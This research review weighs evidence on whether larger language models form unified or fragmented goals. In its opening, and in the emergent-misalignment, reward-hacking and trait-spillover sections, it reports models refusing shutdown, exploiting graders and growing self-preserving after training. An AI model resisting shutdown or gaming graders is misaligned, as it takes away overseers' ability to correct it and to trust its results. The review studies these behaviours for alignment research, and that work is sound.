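In one test, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, all 20 of the most influential passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but had a similar theme.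 They included a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer HAL faces being left behind, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Larger models also drew on more abstract connections in mathematics, programming and cross-language answers. This suggests that what they learn from one text carries over to others that differ on the surface. In the toy model of reinforcement learning, wider transfer of this kind would help a general habit spread.

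Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data, and their estimates describe small changes around the finished model, so they would miss a major reorganisation during training. They also studied only pretraining, whereas the habits in the toy model spread during RL. Even the abstract connections depended on word order, since passages had almost no influence when the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt.

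Grosse and colleagues found that examples or descriptions of similar behaviour were the main influence on role-playing answers, and concluded that the model was imitating them, not planning in a sophisticated way. The shutdown example therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of a general aim to survive. A larger model might have a more abstract idea of a character who wants to live, but act like that character only when the conversation calls for one.

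### Correct outputs from fractured parts

A network can transfer well and answer correctly without using one mechanism for one idea. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

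In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and the same weights produce both sides of the skull. Changing a single weight can open or close the mouth while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetric until the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network represents one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

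Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. In their example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects, though a single procedure that is less reliable with some words could make the same mistakes. They accept that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture could still be there, since the trained network draws its skull perfectly despite being fractured.

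Studies of the internals of later models provide some evidence against this for addition. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements and in citations where the volume number and the journal's founding date determine the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for one citation changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku therefore reuses part of its addition procedure in very different contexts. The procedure has several parallel parts, including one that estimates the sum's size and one that finds its last digit.

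The skull example shows that gradient descent can leave duplicates in a small network, but it doesn't show how common they are in language models. If they are common, a large model could have many separate versions of "what the user wants" and still pass every test of transfer.

### Specialists close to the pretrained weights

Some of the strongest evidence that size favours specialization comes from adding random noise to a model's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and measured how often it made them better at a task. They define the density of good solutions as

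δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the list of weights, ε is the noise, s is the score on the task and m is the improvement required. Density rose with model size for several values of m. In the larger models, small random changes often produced a better solver for a particular task.

Most of these improved models were specialists, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. To measure this, Gan and Isola made 500 altered versions of each model and ranked them on each of seven tasks in mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry. They then calculated spectral discordance, which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Spectral discordance also rose with model size.

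Rising discordance suggests that in larger models, a weight change that improves one task is less likely to improve the rest, so RL might more easily build separate habits. But RL uses gradient descent, which picks out changes that raise the score, and these could carry over much more widely than random changes do.

Small models may also show low discordance because noise damages their basic command of language. Their scores on all seven tasks would then fall together, and the rankings would agree even if the tasks shared nothing useful. A larger model that tolerates the noise better would show more varied results.

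Some specialists differ only superficially. Gan and Isola took a majority vote among the 50 best versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Correcting the format of answers accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the score, and solving problems the original model got wrong accounted for 12.3. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař adds that specialists can be dense without being easy to find, and reports mixed results from searching for them in a small set of directions.

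The variety of the training data, as well as model size, affects how many specialists surround a model. In a simpler experiment, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves. Networks trained only on straight lines had neighbours that behaved almost identically, while those trained on several kinds of curve had neighbours that continued the same curve in many ways. Gan and Isola also report that specialists are rare around models with too little training.

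These specialists are models that training could produce, not separate parts of the original model. Their density shows that a large model can easily become better at one task at the expense of others, but not whether it already has a different aim for each task.

### One concept under opposite instructions

Lindsey and colleagues' experiments also show why shared features are weak evidence for a shared goal. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. Some represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite, while separate features represented the language.

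The researchers then suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although this took about six times the features' normal strength. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model can thus use the same representation of smallness to produce either a synonym or an antonym, and a few other features determine which.

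Aims could work the same way, with a few task-specific features determining whether the agent tries to give customers what they asked for. Those features would be such a small part of the total that the measured overlap would be almost the same whether the agent tried to satisfy the customer in every task or in only half of them.

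## Do larger models have more unified preferences and aims?

A few features could determine what a model aims at, so some researchers instead study its choices and mistakes, or give it a new habit and see how far the habit spreads. Several of these studies include models of different sizes. But they measure consistency or spread, either of which can change while the number of goals stays the same.

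### One ranking for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or the United States introducing a carbon tax. They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

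They then tried to summarise each model's answers by giving every outcome a utility. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If a horse has a mean of 1 and a kayak a mean of 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse about 73% of the time. When utilities of this kind predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the model's answers come close to following a single ranking.

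The utilities predicted more of these choices in more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

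These results are evidence against one kind of fragmented agent. Suppose a model compares jobs A and B by salary, B and C by commute, and C and A by prestige. Using a different rule for each pair can easily lead to a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model with almost no cycles probably compares most outcomes on a common scale.

However, an agent can have many goals and still rank outcomes consistently. If it gives points for money, animal welfare and scientific discovery and adds them up, its preferences never form a cycle. The agent with 1,000 tasks could likewise have 1,000 separate aims and rank outcomes by adding up how well each aim is met. Its ranking might also have no influence on its work, since choosing between a kayak and a horse is a different task from booking a flight or reconciling an account.

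One experiment comes closer to testing whether narrow aims derive from broader ones. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios with two starting states and two end states, in which a good start made a good ending more likely. In more capable models, the utility of a starting state was closer to the value calculated from the utilities of the end states and the chances of reaching them. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic chances, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Larger models may therefore value some things as means to others, as Ngo's account of merging aims requires. But they could also have learned from text that people approve of hard work.

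The same doubt applies to the whole study. More capable models had utilities that were more similar to each other, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest overlapping pretraining data as the reason. A model that knows more about how people rank outcomes could give more consistent answers without having more unified aims of its own.

The study also can't isolate the effect of size. It plots cycles against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of parameter counts, and the models come from several developers with different data and training methods.

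Weak models may also do badly for a reason that has little to do with values. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options gives it a 50% preference for every pair, and the calculated rate of cycles is 25%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference. GPT-4o's answers support this interpretation for that model. It always picked the first option when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. A model with half a billion parameters might instead answer "A" because it can't follow the question, so part of the fall in cycles could mean only that larger models are better at taking the test.

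### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences stay consistent as an outcome gets gradually better or worse. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. After several checks, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders.

They then asked models to choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and fixed statement, they plotted how often the model chose each step, which gave 3,000 curves per model. A model that prefers a decent apartment to a horse should also prefer an excellent apartment to the horse, so a curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next. They also used a statistical test to check whether the model's choices reliably tracked the steps.

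| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Curves that never fall: reasoning on | Reliable trend: reasoning off | Reliable trend: reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Consistency didn't simply rise with size. On the main measure, the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Ministral-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

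Reasoning before answering had a larger effect in this family. It added 17 to 33 percentage points, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest model without it. However, the gains were small for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

The GPT-5.4 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because OpenAI doesn't publish the models' parameter counts and their training may differ. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, could itself make preferences more consistent.

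The main measure, the share of curves that never fall, also counts completely flat curves as passes. A model that prefers the horse to all seven apartments passes on that curve, even if the quality of the apartment makes no difference to its choice. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but also unusually flat curves and the lowest share with a reliable trend, 58.0%. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall but lowered the share with a reliable trend. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from firm choices that ignore the differences between steps.

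### Why the two tests disagree

A fall on a ladder implies a kind of cycle. The model prefers the excellent apartment to the decent one and the decent one to the horse, but it prefers the horse to the excellent apartment. Capable models have almost no cycles in one study and many falls in the other, which may seem odd.

Ajayi and colleagues explain that Mazeika and colleagues tested whether choices among a fixed set of outcomes were consistent with one another, whereas the ladders test whether the same preferences extend to new versions of those outcomes.

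The scoring is also strict, because each curve has six steps and fails if any one of them is a fall. If each step had an independent 5% chance of being a fall, about 74% of curves (0.95^6) would pass, which is roughly GPT-5.4-Mini's score with reasoning. Under the same independence assumption, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% implies that about 8.5% of its steps are falls.

Neighbouring steps are also much more alike than most pairs from a list of 500 outcomes. A little noise will rarely change a choice between receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting Earth, but it can easily make a decent apartment score slightly higher than a good one. The models could clearly identify the intended order, since GPT-5.4 followed it about 99% of the time when it compared the steps directly. Most curves rose overall. On average, the best-fitting curve that never falls explained about 93% of the variation in a model's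 choices.

The range of models tested may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters. The smallest model that Ajayi and colleagues tested had 3 billion, and most of their models were newer. Consistency could improve quickly among weak models and then level off.

Inconsistent answers on the ladders don't show that a model has many goals. For example, an agent that seeks reward in every task could waver between two apartments because neither choice affects its reward.

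### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way on each attempt. To measure this, they split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the split between bias and variance that compares probabilities.

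They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times. To study size, they used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their mistakes were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, larger models' mistakes were less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

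Reasoning length had a clearer effect. In Qwen3 and in three commercial models, error-incoherence was higher on questions that required longer reasoning. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question by reasoning length, the group with longer reasoning was more inconsistent, although both groups were about equally accurate. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence on a set of difficult science questions.

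This need not conflict with the benefit of reasoning on the ladders, because switching reasoning on is different from a model happening to reason for longer than usual. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one of the models tested. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because independent errors partly cancel out.

A model's error-incoherence can rise even as its answers vary less. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1. Its total error falls from 10 to 2, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 20% to 50%. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique published on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that this technical measure differs from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. RobertM also argues that larger models were more coherent in most of the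 settings, and that the experiments don't justify the paper's conclusions about future risks.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that they used tasks they believe reward the behaviour developers want. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. For example, a model that reliably learned to please a faulty grader would make very consistent mistakes.

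Their synthetic experiment shows most clearly why inconsistent errors don't imply many goals. They trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl. The networks saw the program's position and predicted its next move. In the test, each network had to follow its own predictions, so an early mistake could affect every later step.

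Larger networks got closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues suggest that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

Every network in this experiment learned from examples with only one objective, but increasing network size still made the remaining errors less consistent. Conversely, an agent with 1,000 aims could score 0 on error-incoherence if it repeated the same mistakes on every attempt at each task. Error-incoherence can't show how many goals an agent has, because it compares repeated attempts at one task rather than behavior across tasks.

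### When narrow training has broad effects

Researchers can test that connection between tasks more directly by teaching a model a behaviour in one narrow area and checking whether its behaviour changes elsewhere. If larger models are pushed harder toward general aims, the behaviour should spread further in them.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found this in models trained to write code with security flaws. When the training examples contained flaws only if a trigger was present, the models became broadly misaligned only when it was present. Misbehaviour across many situations can therefore still depend on a narrow condition.

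In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why the broad habit forms. They trained a model to give harmful advice on one subject, such as medicine. The model learned to do this without misbehaving elsewhere only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects.

They found that the general solution fitted the training examples better than the narrow one for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable when they disturbed it, and it had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text. Perhaps the model already had a general concept of harmful behaviour from pretraining, so acting on it everywhere required a smaller change than restricting it to medicine.

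This is some of the best evidence that training can favour a general disposition over a narrow one that fits the same examples. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two within the same model, which doesn't show whether the general one's advantage grows with size. The effect doesn't require a very large model, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in one with half a billion parameters in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

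In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models of different sizes (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B) on harmless examples of cheating, in which an answer exploits the way a grader scores it. The models then exploited graders in new settings. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down. This wider misalignment was weaker in the smaller models.

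Qureshi also concludes, in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of that study's researchers, that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones. However, a stronger model may also learn the narrow behaviour more thoroughly. If one model cheats on 90% of the training tasks and another on 50%, they could behave differently elsewhere because one learned to cheat more, not because it applied what it learned more broadly. A fair comparison would train both until they cheated equally often.

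Something other than a goal may also cause a broad change in behaviour. Evans's leading explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. OpenAI found support for this in GPT-4o, where features associated with a "misaligned persona" became more active after such training. Misalignment rose when researchers strengthened the most important of these features and fell when they weakened it. A model playing a villain could behave badly in every task without pursuing the same outcome in all of them.

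### How 24 traits affect one another

Emergent misalignment is a striking case, so it is a poor guide to how much habits usually spread. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, including honesty, cooperation, power-seeking and caring about animals, and increased each in turn to see how the other 23 changed.

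The experiments used an ordinary chat model with 9 billion parameters, the same model before chat training, and a 120-billion-parameter model from another family. Depending on the model, a trait was increased through instructions, examples in the prompt, finetuning on 50 answers, or RL. Another language model scored the results.

The other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the target trait. This ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and both model sizes. Finetuning also affected similar traits across models, and the changes in one model had a correlation of 0.71 with those predicted from the other two.

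These results don't show habits spreading further in the larger model, but they don't rule it out, because the two models came from different families and were trained differently. One pass through the finetuning examples had no measurable effect on the larger model, so the researchers gave it three. Hunter and colleagues caution that even larger models might behave differently.

Some effects of training were hard to reconcile with a single drive behind all the traits. Training a model to be cooperative made it comply more with harmful requests, but also made it less agreeable and less caring toward the user. Training a model to say it was sentient increased its tendency toward self-preservation.

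Hunter and colleagues looked for factors, meaning groups of traits that rise and fall together, and found that three factors accounted for about half of the variation in 19 of the traits. One grouped narcissism with power-seeking and flattery, another contrasted caring with punitiveness, and a third grouped honesty with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Their statistical test for choosing the number of factors supported three for both versions of the 9-billion-parameter model and four for the larger one. If size pushed strongly toward a single aim, we might expect fewer factors in the larger model, though one comparison between different model families is weak evidence.

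Much of the change also had little to do with which trait the researchers trained. The average effect of training on other traits predicted the results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. In the 9-billion-parameter chat model, training on almost anything moved behaviour back toward how the model behaved before chat training. Two habits can therefore change together because finetuning weakens earlier training, even if they share no aim.

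*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest in which members of the team also invited outsiders to predict the results of finetuning. One entry was a forecast based on simplicity bias. This forecast assumed that training picks up the simplest feature of the examples, such as their tone or format, and that traits change together when they share that feature. With unanswered items counted as predictions of no change, it scored 0.19 and tied for last among 16 entries. A forecast based on human personality scored 0.30, and the highest possible score was 0.85. The low score is evidence against this version of the theory, but Claude had to turn a short description of it into hundreds of predictions, and another interpretation might do better.

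### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training provides another test, because developers want good behaviour to spread from one task to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas of its own, where its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

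Training directly on situations like those in the test was less useful because it improved the score on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. The model could have learned a rule for one kind of dilemma, which would be another entry in design A's table.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

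Neither report compares models of different sizes, so they can't show whether narrow learning becomes less common as models grow, but they do show that it still happens in large commercial models. The May results also point to the content of the training as a cause. Both kinds of training were about ethical dilemmas, but practice on close copies of the test had narrow effects, while training the model to advise other people changed how the model itself behaved. Differences in training may similarly explain why reward-seeking grew in o3 but not in Olmo 3.
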